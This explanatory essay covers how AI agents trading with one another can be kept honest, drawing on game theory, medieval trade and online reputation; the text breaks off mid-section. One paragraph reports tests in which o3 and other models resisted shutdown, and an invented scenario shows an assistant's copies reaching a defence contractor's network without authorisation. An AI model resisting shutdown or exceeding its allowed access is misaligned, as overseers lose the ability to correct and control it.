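# Trust, reputation and enforceable agreements among AI agents

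## The problem of relying on strangers, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task over many steps with little supervision. It can search the web, run code, send messages and spend money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents now buy services from one another as well as from people, and like traders before them, they need a way to rely on strangers.

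Suppose an agent working for a small museum needs an audio guide translated into Portuguese. It finds another agent that offers translation for $200, payable now, with delivery by the next morning. The museum's agent has only the seller's name, description and payment address, none of which shows who owns the seller. It pays. The seller may deliver a good translation, one that reads well but leaves out a third of the guide, or nothing at all. If the translation is missing or incomplete, the seller's name may already be gone from the listings by morning.

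The museum may be unable to get its money back. x402, a payment standard launched in May 2025, lets a program request something, receive a price and pay in digital currency within a single exchange of messages. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), this suits small purchases of data or computing, which arrive at once, but fails for goods that arrive later, because the payment is instant and irreversible. A buyer can instead pay into escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the work is done. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents registered on the Ethereum blockchain, describes both forms of payment. A buyer can sometimes lose more than the price. If the museum's agent also gives the seller the password to the museum's website to upload the text, the seller can damage or leak what is already there. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out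 that it is hard to put a limit on such losses in advance.

In February 2026 an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, called payment without delivery "the fundamental problem blocking the agent economy". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces the post. The post advertised an escrow service, so it is poor evidence of how often sellers fail to deliver.

A person who pays a human translator has several protections. A platform can suspend the translator's account and, if it has checked a bank account or an identity document, make it hard to open another. The buyer can leave a bad review, send next month's work elsewhere or, as a last resort, go to court. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asked whom a customer could sue if an agent "made off with your deposit". The customer could try to sue whoever set the agent going, but that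 person may be impossible or too expensive to find, and courts seldom hold people responsible for conduct they could neither foresee nor prevent. Few people would sue even a human translator over $200, so most everyday trust between strangers has to rest on something cheaper than a lawsuit.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model of this problem. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the name to a story about prison sentences that the mathematician Albert Tucker later made up to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

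Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The museum's purchase fits this game if both sides act at the same moment. The buyer sends either real money or a worthless payment, and the seller sends either a proper translation or rubbish. The table uses the usual numbers, which also appear in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and lists the buyer's points first in each pair.

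| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The points represent whatever a person cares about, or how well the outcome serves the goal an agent is pursuing. In a single round, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

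If the buyer cooperates, the seller gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the buyer defects, the seller gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The seller does better by defecting in either case, and the same reasoning holds for the buyer. Two players who reason this way end up with 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. A situation like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

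Paying in advance does not help, because once the money has arrived, the seller gets 3 points for delivering and 5 for keeping the money without delivering. A buyer that foresees this expects 0 from paying and 1 from staying away, so the trade never happens. Payment on delivery only moves the risk to the seller.

### Four supports for cooperation

A seller that defects on a buyer that has cooperated gets 5 points instead of 3. People have found four main ways to make the seller lose more by defecting than the 2 points it gains.

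The simplest support is repeated dealing. If the museum orders a translation every month, a seller that cheats in January gains 5 points once but loses the 3 it could have had in February, in March and so on. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues, who knew they would play a hundred rounds, often cooperated. Repeated dealing works without a court or any other third party, provided the same two parties meet again and recognise each other.

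Reputation extends the effect to people who have never met. A reputation is a record of past conduct, attached to an identity, that others use when they decide how to deal with its holder. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes two functions of such records. They inform people, as when a buyer on eBay sees how a seller treated earlier customers. They also reward and punish, since eBay sellers with strong histories can charge more, and Uber drivers whose ratings fall too low can lose access to the platform. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, worth as much as the future business it attracts. In this account, reputation restrains a seller only if the value of the lost record plus the cost of starting again exceeds what the seller can gain by cheating now. Abandoning a bad name to start again under a new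 one is called an identity reset. If a seller can do this and quickly rebuild a good reputation, the threat of losing the old one does little to deter cheating.

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs directly, because a court can order the party that breaks it to pay. This requires that there be someone the court can order to pay. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that trade in which one side performs later depends on property law, contract law and the law of agency (the rules on when one party can bind another). It also depends on registration, since a firm must be on a public register before it can sue or be sued. They found that AI agents lacked such a system of identity and registration.

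The fourth support is property that can be forfeited. If the seller puts down a deposit, called a stake, and loses more than 2 points of it for failing to deliver, honest work becomes the better choice even if the buyer never learns who the seller is. Somebody still has to hold the stake, somebody has to judge whether the translation was good, and the seller needs something to put down. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a blockchain market in which agents that own nothing could pledge their reputation as collateral. Such a pledge is worth only what the seller would lose by abandoning its record in an identity reset.

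All four can turn a promise into a credible commitment, which others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would do too much harm to whoever made it. Each depends on something that persists, whether that is a party who will deal with the others again, a name that stays with the same party, a defendant who can be sued, or a deposit that can be forfeited. People get most of this persistence from having a body, without anyone having to arrange it, but an AI agent is made up differently.

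### The parts of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended settings, such as making phone calls or buying goods online.

A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, set during training. They determine how the model responds to any text. They do not change in ordinary use, so a model that was cheated this morning has the same weights this afternoon.

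The instructions are text given to the model before it starts work. They may describe a role, a set of rules and a goal. The same model could be told to "translate accurately and keep customers happy" or to "collect as many deposits as possible", and the two agents would behave very differently.

Tools are programs the model can operate by issuing commands, such as a web browser, a code editor or a digital wallet. They set the limits of what the agent can do in the world.

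Memory is the information an agent keeps outside the model's weights, usually as text. It includes the current conversation and any notes or files carried over from earlier ones. An agent "remembers" a promise only if the model receives text recording it when the promise is relevant, and an operator can edit or erase that text.

A further layer of software, the harness, connects these parts and keeps the work going. Every part can be replaced. In January 2026 an agent on Moltbook posted that an hour earlier it had been Claude Opus 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic, and that it was now Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Someone had changed one access key. The account kept its name, but researchers disagree about whether it was still the same agent. Conversely, Hu and colleagues report that most of the agent products listed in a 2025 index rely on just three families of models, GPT, Claude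 and Gemini, so products with different names and owners often share the same weights.

### Instances, copies and deletion

One set of weights can run as many copies at once. Each copy, called an instance, has its own conversation, tools and memory. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the separate running copies of an ordinary computer program. A popular model has millions of instances running at once. One instance has no information about another unless some channel connects them.

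"Copying an agent" can therefore mean several things. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes copying the weights alone, copying the weights and instructions, and copying the whole conversation so far as well. The first produces a new agent with the same abilities, and the second a new agent with the same job. Only the third also has the original's record of what it has done and promised. Who can make each kind of copy depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them privately. The owner of an agent built on a closed model cannot copy the weights, but can save the instructions and memory and start as many new instances as the provider will sell.

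Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon in which these operations are routine. An agent there is a name plus a set of stored records, the most important of which is a log of every message and action. While the agent sleeps, only the records exist and no program is running. Its keepers can then do four things to it:

- **Fork it.** A new agent starts from any point in the old agent's log and inherits everything up to that point, with permissions no wider than the original's.
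- **Rewind it.** The agent goes back to an earlier turn, and the system restores the files that it had changed since. The log keeps the later entries, but the model no longer receives them.
- **Retire it.** The agent loses its working directory and its permissions, so nothing can run under its name again.
- **Collect it.** The system deletes a retired agent's inbox and its own copy of its instructions, along with the programs that it wrote. The log stays.

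None of this changes anything outside the system, which can cause problems for a trading partner. If the translation agent takes the museum's $200 and its owner then rewinds it to the previous evening, the payment still stands, but the model that resumes work can't see any record of the order. If the owner instead forks the agent just after the payment, two agents have the same record of accepting the job, although the museum has paid for only one translation. An honest owner can resolve either problem by reading the log, but a dishonest owner could cause it on purpose, and some systems keep no log, or keep one that the owner can wipe.

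Deleting an agent is even easier. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection. The copies consult agents from several other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the house to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The story is invented, but Kimi K2.5 could already direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

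Engineers who want agents to last have started to distinguish between these operations. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) separates moving an agent to a new model or machine from restarting it, duplicating it and deriving a descendant from it. It also sets rules for who may authorise a successor, but these bind only the systems that adopt them.

### Three kinds of relationship between agents

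The prisoner's dilemma assumes two players with separate interests. Agents do not always fit that description, and evidence about one kind of relationship may be of little use for understanding another.

**Agents of different owners.** The museum's agent and the translation agent are an example. Each serves its own principal, so the dilemma applies in full, even if both run on the same weights. A Claude instance told to buy at a low price and another told to sell at a high price are still on opposite sides of the deal. The four supports matter most in this case, but they are also hardest to supply because no single party controls both agents.

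**Agents of one owner.** A company that runs forty agents can read their records, rewrite their instructions and retire the ones that misbehave, so it has less need of courts. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents inside a firm might be built without the human inclination to shirk. But they note that developers typically train agents towards narrow targets, such as the number of customers served, and two agents with separate targets and a shared budget face a social dilemma. Human firms resolve many of these conflicts through informal give and take, helped by money and the memory of past favours. Hadfield and Koh leave open what would serve the same purpose among agents.

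**Copies of one model that share a goal.** If two copies care only about a common result, they judge each outcome by their combined score, which is 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating raises that total whatever the other copy does, so the copies face no dilemma and need no contract with each other. Outsiders, however, have a new difficulty in deterring copies, which Arbel and colleagues explain with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will willingly take the blame, or give all she owns to Betty so that nobody can seize it as compensation, so only a penalty on both will work.

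It is uncertain how often real copies share a goal. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with attempts to shut it down. It did so less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. A few changes of wording are weak evidence for this, and the first affected only o3. Even copies that share a goal need a way to tell a true copy from an impostor, since any agent can send a message claiming to be a copy.

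The subject is relevant to loss of control over AI because many limited agents might together do what none could do alone, as members of a human organisation do. But human organisations rely on institutions such as courts, property and lasting records, which agents may lack.

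## What history and field studies show about cooperation among people

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, who wanted to sell pepper in Sicily could travel with it or send it to a representative in Palermo. The owner did not know what the pepper had sold for, so the representative could report a low price and keep the difference. He could also neglect the goods or disappear with them.

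### The Maghribi traders

The best-known study of how merchants coped with this concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa. Their papers survive because a synagogue in Fustat had a storeroom, the Geniza, for old writings that might contain the name of God. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders formed what he called a coalition, whose members mostly hired one another as representatives, passed on news of misconduct by letter, and avoided anyone who had cheated one of them. A man who stole from one merchant therefore stood to lose the business of all the others.

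*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) explains, without relying on loyalty, why a merchant would refuse to hire a capable man who had cheated someone else. If everyone expects that nobody will hire a known cheat, he has little future business to protect, so he is more likely to steal again than a man with a clean record. Each merchant therefore does better by hiring someone else, and the boycott holds even if nobody punishes those who ignore it. But if everyone expects only the victim to react, the cheat has as much to lose as anyone, and other merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif attributes this second pattern to the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts.

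The boycott also depends on traders hearing how other traders behave. About 15 percent of the content of the Geniza letters concerns other traders' behaviour. By contrast, a historian who read thousands of sixteenth-century Genoese letters found none that gave details of a deal to outsiders.

One of Greif's cases shows that a boycott could start on a rumour and do lasting harm to an innocent trader. Abun ben Sadaqa, who traded in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi merchant's money. According to Greif, nobody charged him in court, but other merchants stopped dealing with him, and he complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Even after he cleared his name, he had little success rebuilding his network.

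Traders could also hold each other's money. Greif found that 71 percent of the Maghribis worked both as merchants and as representatives, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A Maghribi accused of cheating therefore usually had capital that the others could withhold. When a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yahya money stopped paying him, so his capital served as a stake even though he had never agreed to put one down.

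*Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) rejected much of this account. It described the traders in Greif's examples as a looser network of trusted associates without a clear membership, rather than a coalition. It also argued that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their representatives, much as European merchants did. The Geniza records might underrepresent these cases, because the Geniza was meant to preserve writing in Hebrew letters and Muslim courts required documents in Arabic script.

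Greif replied that all the sources his critics cited contained at most four lawsuits between Maghribi traders over such dealings, none of them before a Muslim court. The Geniza did contain legal papers in Arabic script, including 159 in one published collection, but they dealt with other matters. The lawsuits he found hardly suggest that traders feared the courts. Yahuda ben Musa formed a partnership in about 1075 with a man who then sent him neither accounts nor money, but he took legal action only in 1085. Yahya's accuser appealed to the court several times without result, and finally threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done.

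The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because a court that everyone feared would also have few cases. Greif makes this point himself. His better evidence is that the Jewish courts struggled to find people who had emigrated and awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. He also accepts that courts helped reputation to work by making misconduct public and settling what counted as misconduct. The two sides are therefore closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, and they disagree largely about how much courts and reputation each mattered. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011), a historian of the same letters, accepted much of the criticism of Greif. She still concluded that the business community, acting as a group, helped to enforce agreements, though in a rather different way than Greif had proposed.

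### A judge without force

Letters suit people who share a circle of acquaintances. At the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, merchants from Flanders and Italy traded with people they might never meet again. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of how a private judge could keep such merchants honest without any power to seize goods or imprison anyone. The judge keeps a list of traders who have failed to pay damages, and each deal follows the same steps:

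1. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other is on the list.
2. If neither is, they trade, and each chooses whether to be honest.
3. A merchant who has been cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and sets the damages.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge adds his name to the list, where his next partner will find it.

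The cheat pays voluntarily in step 5, if the damages cost him less than the trade he would lose by being on the list. The condition in step 3 matters because enquiries cost money, and without it merchants would be tempted to save the fee and leave the checking to others. With the list, merchants also don't have to follow the affairs of everyone at the fair, since each needs to ask about only one person at a time.

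All this assumes that the judge is honest. *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit, 2007), a set of lecture notes by the economist Avinash Dixit, examines a simpler figure, a record-keeper who sells customers information about their partners' past conduct and might take a bribe to conceal it. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section can show how the fee keeps him honest. Suppose people value a steady income of 1 point a round at 10 points today, and the fee is 1 point a round. A customer who cheats gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3). From then on he earns 1 point a round instead of 2 (3 minus the fee), a loss worth 10 points today, so he stays honest. A customer who wants to cheat would pay a bribe of at most 2 points, and the record-keeper who took it would risk losing future fees worth 10 points today.

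With these numbers, any fee between 0.2 and 1.8 points keeps both of them honest. A lower fee makes the bribe worth more than the job, and a higher one leaves customers too little to gain from honesty. The range shrinks as people become less patient, and it disappears once they value that steady income of 1 point at less than 2 points today.

Historians doubt that the judge in the 1990 model ever existed. In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), the legal historian Emily Kadens argued that medieval merchants had no common body of custom across Europe and relied heavily on contracts and local law. Stephen Sachs studied the records of the fair at St Ives in England and found that its court sat under the authority of the local abbot. Edwards and Ogilvie found that in Champagne itself, the rulers provided courts and officials to enforce agreements.

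The model still proves that a list of unpaid judgments could support honest trade without force, but it is poor evidence that such a list ever did. Hu and colleagues, like many writers on online trust, begin their history of reputation systems with the law merchant and the Champagne fairs, although this example is much more reliable as theory than as history.

### Pastures and irrigation canals

Hundreds of farmers may use the same pasture. Each gains by adding another cow, but if they all do so, the grass runs out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource for generations with others that had failed. She found that the lasting arrangements tended to have eight features, which she called design principles.

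One was that everyone knew who had the right to use the resource and where its boundaries lay. Without this, people who limited their own use might only be leaving more for outsiders.

Another was monitoring, by the users themselves or by people who answered to them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded their share and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. On some irrigation canals, monitoring took almost no effort. Farmers took turns drawing water, and the next in line was usually nearby and would notice if his neighbour ran over time.

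Sanctions were graduated, so a first offence often brought only a small fine, and penalties rose for people who kept breaking the rules. Even a small fine shows the offender that someone is watching and reassures the others that they are not the only ones complying. It also leaves room for a farmer who made a mistake or had a bad year, whereas a Maghribi trader who lost his reputation had no similar way to regain it.

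Under the remaining principles, the rules fit local conditions, the people who live under them can help change them, and the community has a cheap way to settle disputes. The government accepts the community's right to organise, and large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside each other.

Ostrom derived the principles from a modest number of cases, so they might have fitted few others. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. However, the principles do not guarantee success everywhere. Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, cites a field experiment by Benjamin Olken on theft from public funds for local construction projects, in which monitoring by local people had disappointing results and the threat of an audit from above worked better. One possible reason is that a farmer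 waiting for water loses directly when his neighbour takes too much, whereas a villager who checks the accounts of a road project does unpaid work for everyone else.

### The price of a good name on eBay

Historical cases seldom let researchers vary reputation while holding everything else fixed. Paul Resnick and colleagues did so in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer in vintage postcards, who had an excellent record on eBay, made up matched pairs of lots. He sold one of each pair under his usual name and the other under one of several new names he controlled, so only the seller's record differed. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more for lots sold under the established name.

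The premium is a real reward for good conduct, but it is small compared with the gain from fraud. A seller who takes the money and sends nothing gains roughly the full price of the lot, which equals the premium on about twelve honest sales. The premium alone would therefore deter only a seller who expected to make many more sales. Sellers on eBay also had reason to fear the platform, the payment company and the law, so we can't credit the site's success to ratings alone.

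In a smaller part of the experiment, one or two negative reviews had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay a new seller. Perhaps buyers already discounted new sellers so heavily that a complaint made little difference. The study covered a single dealer in cheap collectibles, and it measured how buyers responded to a seller's record, not whether the record made sellers honest.

Ratings can also become less informative. Hu and colleagues report that nearly all listings on the rental site Airbnb have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in online ratings reflects more lenient reviewers rather than better service. The Geniza letters were less uniformly positive. Traders wrote them to people whose money was at risk, and had good reason to warn their partners.

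### Relationships and rules

Each of these arrangements depends on people finding out what others have done, which gets harder as a group grows. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models this effect by placing traders around a circle. They meet near neighbours more often than distant traders, and news of cheating travels better over short distances. But distant traders have more to offer each other. A pepper seller, for example, has more to gain from trading with Sicily than with the shop next door.

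In a small circle of traders, news of cheating reaches enough future partners to keep everyone honest. Beyond a certain size, a trader can cheat someone on the far side, and many of his next partners will never hear of it. For plausible values in the model, the range of honest dealing then shrinks, so traders also cheat some closer neighbours whom they would have treated honestly in a smaller circle. If news fades quickly enough with distance, honest dealing can disappear altogether.

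According to *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, each new member of an informal network adds to the cost of watching and communicating, while a legal system has a large fixed cost for making laws and setting up the means to enforce them. Law therefore becomes cheaper once enough people share that cost. Dixit's lecture notes add that groups of middling size do worst, because they are too large to govern themselves and too small to justify the expense of courts. Even a large society with good courts may do less well per person than a small community that needs none.

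Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson modelled the same tension from the trader's side. A larger network offers more profitable partners but makes a trader less likely to meet any one of them again, so informal networks have a best size.

Li (2003), in *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance*, describes what people need to know to manage without courts. Before a deal, they need to know a partner's reputation and credit history; during it, whether he can still pay; and if he defaults, who he is and where his assets are. Friends and relatives learn much of this through ordinary life. Strangers need accountants, auditors, notaries and rating agencies to collect it, and countries build up these services slowly. Li gives the example of red traffic lights, which nearly everyone obeys in some countries and hardly anyone obeys in others, though most countries have had the same rule for decades.

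Li used this theory to explain both why East Asian economies grew fast while relying on informal agreements and why they fell into financial crisis in 1997, after opening their financial markets. He criticized rival explanations for relying on hindsight, although his own also came after the crisis.

Informal enforcement can be extended without a full legal system. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* describes an arrangement in which a monitor in each small market detects cheating and passes the news to monitors elsewhere. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, examined more than 200 letters from the Maghribi traders and found a similar structure. Traders in each centre formed a dense local cluster, and a smaller number of ties joined the clusters, so news could cross the Mediterranean without every trader having to follow every other. In her account, private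 enforcement does not require a small, close-knit group, which answers part of the objection that the Maghribi coalition lacked clear boundaries.

Dixit's limit on group size comes from the difficulty of spreading news, so it should rise as spreading news gets easier. AI agents can look up a party's record in a fraction of a second, wherever that party is, so a group of them might grow far larger than any medieval network before the spread of news limited it. This helps only if the record still describes the party using the name it is filed under.

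### What the working arrangements had in common

The cases are fairly strong evidence that a society lacking one of the four supports for cooperation may be able to rely on the others. The Maghribis sustained long-distance trade even though courts could do little about a dishonest representative. The Genoese shared less gossip and relied more on contracts and courts. Farmers managed pastures with fines and watchful neighbours, and eBay let strangers trade by attaching a record to each name. None of the four supports was at full strength in every case, so AI agents don't necessarily need a copy of every human institution.

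Substitution has a drawback, however. In an example from Dixit's lecture notes, two firms cooperate because each values the relationship, and an ordinary court-enforced contract is the fallback if one cheats. If courts improve slightly, the fallback becomes more attractive and the cheat has less to lose. The informal arrangement may then break down before the courts are good enough to replace it. Mature systems avoid some of this by having courts and informal enforcement work together. Dixit's 2009 address describes trade associations that settle disputes through their own arbitrators, who often understand the business better than a judge would and can drive a dishonest member out of the trade. If the loser ignores the ruling, a state court enforces it without hearing the case again.

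In all the cases where cooperation worked, participants could identify one another, information about conduct reached the people who needed it, and misconduct brought a loss that the offender cared about. The evidence is skewed towards successes, since trading networks that collapsed in their first year left few letters. It therefore supports the claim that successful groups met these conditions better than the claim that meeting them makes a group succeed.

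Somebody also has to carry out the sanction, often to their own disadvantage, and the cases differ most on this point. The Maghribi merchant avoided a known cheat out of self-interest, and the official in Törbel earned half the fine. Medieval merchant guilds boycotted rulers who abused any of their members, but a ruler could offer individual traders a special deal to come back, so the guilds had to threaten their own members with a boycott as well. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid to punish cheats they would never meet again, apparently out of anger, a motive that groups of people can draw on without having to design it.

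People can also hire force to protect property and enforce agreements, but the practice has an ugly history. Dixit traces the Sicilian mafia to landowners who hired the toughest bandits as guards. Protecting one estate sent thieves to its neighbours, who then needed protection too. In his model, an enforcer punishes anyone who cheats a customer, and traders who refuse to pay the enforcer have to stay out of the market. With the payoffs used above, the enforcer can charge up to 3 points a round, the entire value of an honest trade. Traders who pay that much are left with nothing, so they are worse off than if everyone had cheated and they had received 1 point each, even though their contracts hold.

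Even a well-informed group has little power over someone who no longer wants anything from it. The Maghribi record includes the case of Abraham ben Saadya, who sent his brother to Fustat with a very large quantity of goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran up a large debt and fled, and the authorities confiscated the goods. The brother got them back by bribery, and Abraham had to ask a court to help him recover them. According to Greif, the brother saw his future in alchemy, so he did not worry much about losing his good name among merchants. An owner who sets up an AI agent for a single theft has just as little to fear from exclusion.

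## Theory: when repeated dealing and reputation keep agents honest

Exclusion deters only sellers that value their future business, and game theorists can calculate how much they must value it before honesty pays.

### How much the future must count

The discount factor, written d here, measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.9, 10 points in the next round are worth 9 points today, and 10 points in the round after that are worth 8.1.

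Suppose the museum's agent and the translation agent play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, and neither knows which round will be the last. Both follow a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. A seller that keeps cooperating earns 3 points a round, worth 3/(1 − d) today. A seller that defects gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d) today. Cooperating is at least as good if

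d ≥ (temptation − cooperation) / (temptation − mutual defection) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

A player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, so even a harsher threat could not keep a less patient seller cooperating in every round. Above the 0.5 threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain, because two agents that expect each other to defect will keep defecting however patient they are.

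The calculation also depends on there being no known last round. If both sides know which round is last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Both will then expect defection in the last round whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players do not always reason this way, as Flood and Dresher's colleagues showed, but an owner who sets a date for retiring an agent gives it a known last round.

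A busy agent should otherwise pass the test easily. If jobs arrive every few seconds, its owner has little reason to value the next job less than the current one, so Gatta and colleagues treat the discount factor as closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. The agent could still fail the test if its identity does not last until the next job.

For example, a seller may have a discount factor of 0.9 but an identity that survives to the next round only half the time, because its owner often replaces it for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Buyers can punish the seller only while it keeps that identity, so its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is below the threshold for cooperation, so the seller does better by defecting. It would cooperate if its identity survived at least 56 percent of the time. The seller also does better by defecting if its identity lasts but the buyer's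 owner keeps wiping the buyer's memory.

### When strangers do the punishing

Most buyers will never meet the same seller twice. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps someone who may never repay it, because others see the help and treat the agent better later.

Suppose a translation agent can share a checked list of technical terms with another agent. Sharing loses it 2 points and gains the other agent 8. Later it will need help worth 8 points from a third agent, which refuses anyone it knows to be selfish but helps anyone whose record it doesn't know. If the third agent has probability q of knowing that the translation agent refused to share, refusing saves 2 points now but loses 8q points on average later. Sharing is the better choice if q is greater than 2/8, or 0.25. Hu and colleagues give the general condition, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund set out in 2005: the chance of knowing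 a partner's record must exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

A public ledger can bring q close to 1 for any given name, but the condition applies to the party behind the name. If that party can return under a new name at no cost, and others still trust strangers by default, q falls to zero for agents with a bad record to escape.

In principle, groups can cooperate without any records. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) proved that players who meet at random, cannot recognise one another and cannot communicate can still, if patient enough, sustain essentially any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Glenn Ellison's earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma relied on contagion, in which anyone who has met a cheat starts cheating too, so defection spreads until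 it reaches the original cheat's own partners.

Contagion is a poor basis for a large market because an accident can start it as easily as deliberate cheating. Ellison's result holds for a group of a given size as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Eric Friedman later showed that if the group grows while the error rate stays fixed, the gains from cooperation disappear. Thousands of agents with occasional network failures are much closer to Friedman's case, so they need records of some kind.

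### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a whole community loses when its members can change identities for free. In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points and the victim loses 1.

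If names are permanent, players can safely cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. The condition for this has the same form as for two players who keep meeting, except that the chance of staying for another round replaces the discount factor. That chance must be at least (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or 0.5. So if names are permanent, a complete public record can make dealing with strangers as safe as dealing with a regular partner.

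When players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The group could deter all cheating by defecting forever once anyone defects, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore assumed a small, constant rate of mistakes, which means that in a large group somebody makes one in almost every round.

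A workable alternative is a strategy called "paying your dues". Established players often defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A newcomer that accepts this gets full cooperation from other established players in the next round. The dues are just large enough to cancel what a player could gain by cheating and starting again as a newcomer. If 10 percent of players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, established players have to defect in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers. The average payoff is then about 5 percent lower than under full cooperation. With 25 percent turnover, it is about 14 percent lower.

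Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better if turnover is below 30 percent, the group is large and the error rate is small but constant. Some honest newcomers have to suffer because others might be cheats using new names. In practice, the dues are often milder than being openly cheated. In an early online market for Magic cards, a trader without a record had to send his cards first and hope to receive the other trader's in return. A new translation agent might have to accept a lower price, or payment only after delivery.

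Turnover could be much higher among AI agents than among card traders. An owner who starts a new agent for every task would pay dues each time, unless the agent could rely on the owner's reputation.

An entry fee for each new name deters cheaters in the same way and wastes nothing if the money goes back to the players. But players differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players care about money one hundredth as much as poor players do, so a fee high enough to keep the rich honest shuts out the poor. A bond that only cheaters forfeit would be fairer, but some authority would have to decide who has cheated.

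Their preferred solution is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person exactly one name for each market, with no link to the person's real identity. The intermediary can sign the name without seeing it, as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Players then cooperate with holders of such names and defect against everyone else, which removes the need for dues. The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell that two requests come from different people.

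### One actor posing as many

A seller with no customers could create fifty fake buyers and have them all praise it. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many to manipulate a system that counts identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur examined whether participants in a network could detect such attacks on their own. He assumed that they know each other only through messages, that no trusted authority exists, and that nobody can break standard encryption. He also assumed that every honest message arrives, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice.

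Participants could require each identity to solve a difficult puzzle within a time limit. Douceur showed that an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can still present a hundred identities. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can reuse its machine to pass them for an unlimited number of identities.

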